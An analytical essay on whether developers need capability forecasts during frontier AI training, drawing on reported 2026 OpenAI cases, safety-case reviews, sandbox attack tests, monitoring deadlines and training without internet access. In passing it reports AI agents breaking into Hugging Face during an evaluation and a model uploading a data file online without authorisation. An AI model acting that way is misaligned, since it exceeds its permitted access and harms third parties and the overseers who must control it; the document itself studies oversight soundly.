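If the danger comes mainly from release, a developer that tests often can manage with a rough forecast. A model that crosses the threshold on the developer's own computers has not yet harmed anyone, and the developer can stop the run, prepare and resume. Each test replaces part of the forecast with a measurement, which shortens the remaining extrapolation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers already plan to test models during training and both before and after deployment.

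On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. This amounts to pausing at a fairly low probability that the model had crossed the threshold, although OpenAI gave no number. Confirmation came 25 days later, so a rule that required it first would have let the halted work continue for most of August.

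In the same case, the evaluations measured abilities that Astra already had, so they could not have given OpenAI time to prepare before the model acquired them. If Astra had passed the Critical threshold some weeks earlier, OpenAI would have been training and using it during those weeks without the safeguards its own framework requires. Even a forecast with an error of 10 points might have prompted the company to start preparing sooner.

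### When training itself carries the risk

Frequent testing is a weaker substitute for forecasting if a model can do harm during training or testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes smaller incidents from training and evaluation. In one, a model that wanted a source to cite put a research data file online, although nobody had authorised the upload. OpenAI cautioned that the reports don't show how common such behaviour is.

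Existing tests can also miss the relevant failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations based on what it had seen.

On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company's long-term aim is a full *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. That paper traces the use of safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extended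 them to decisions about development, including training. OpenAI concedes that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it and monitoring it. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how the review works. Someone who didn't help make the training team's case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, and the team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the case, OpenAI should pause every affected run.

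In the invented example, the developer continues the run unless the chance of crossing the threshold is too high. The guidelines reverse the burden of proof, so the developer stops unless it can show that the run is safe enough. A forecast that the model will stay below a threshold is at most one part of that argument. If the forecast is too imprecise to show this, the developer has to rely on containment and monitoring instead.

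Developers still need a forecast between reviews. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends using checkpoints from frontier runs to attack its own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, after a safety analysis of the attack. A sandbox that withstands this week's checkpoint may not withstand one from three weeks later, so the developer has to predict how much more capable the model will become before the next attack test. This extrapolation is far shorter than the one from proxy runs to the finished model, but an error in the forecast could have immediate consequences.

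Monitoring shortens the delay further. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Weekly capability tests are slower, but an attack lasting only minutes would be over before either deadline.

OpenAI's later decisions relied more on safeguards than on predicted scores. It resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, after teams of AI agents had tried to break out of their restricted environments and the company had fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls for frontier training without live internet access and a safety review before a model advances to each new stage. Cutting off internet access limits the harm if a model crosses a capability threshold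 during training, so the forecast can be less precise.

AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says that capability tests are enough to argue that a model is safe only while it lacks the abilities needed for severe harm. Once a model has those abilities, the developer can't justify continuing the training run with a more precise forecast of the model's score, and needs evidence about how the model behaves and whether its safeguards work.

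Some of that evidence requires extrapolation too. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on August 28. The smaller runs were proxies for the larger model's behaviour rather than its benchmark score, but OpenAI did not estimate in its announcement how accurately they would predict that behaviour.
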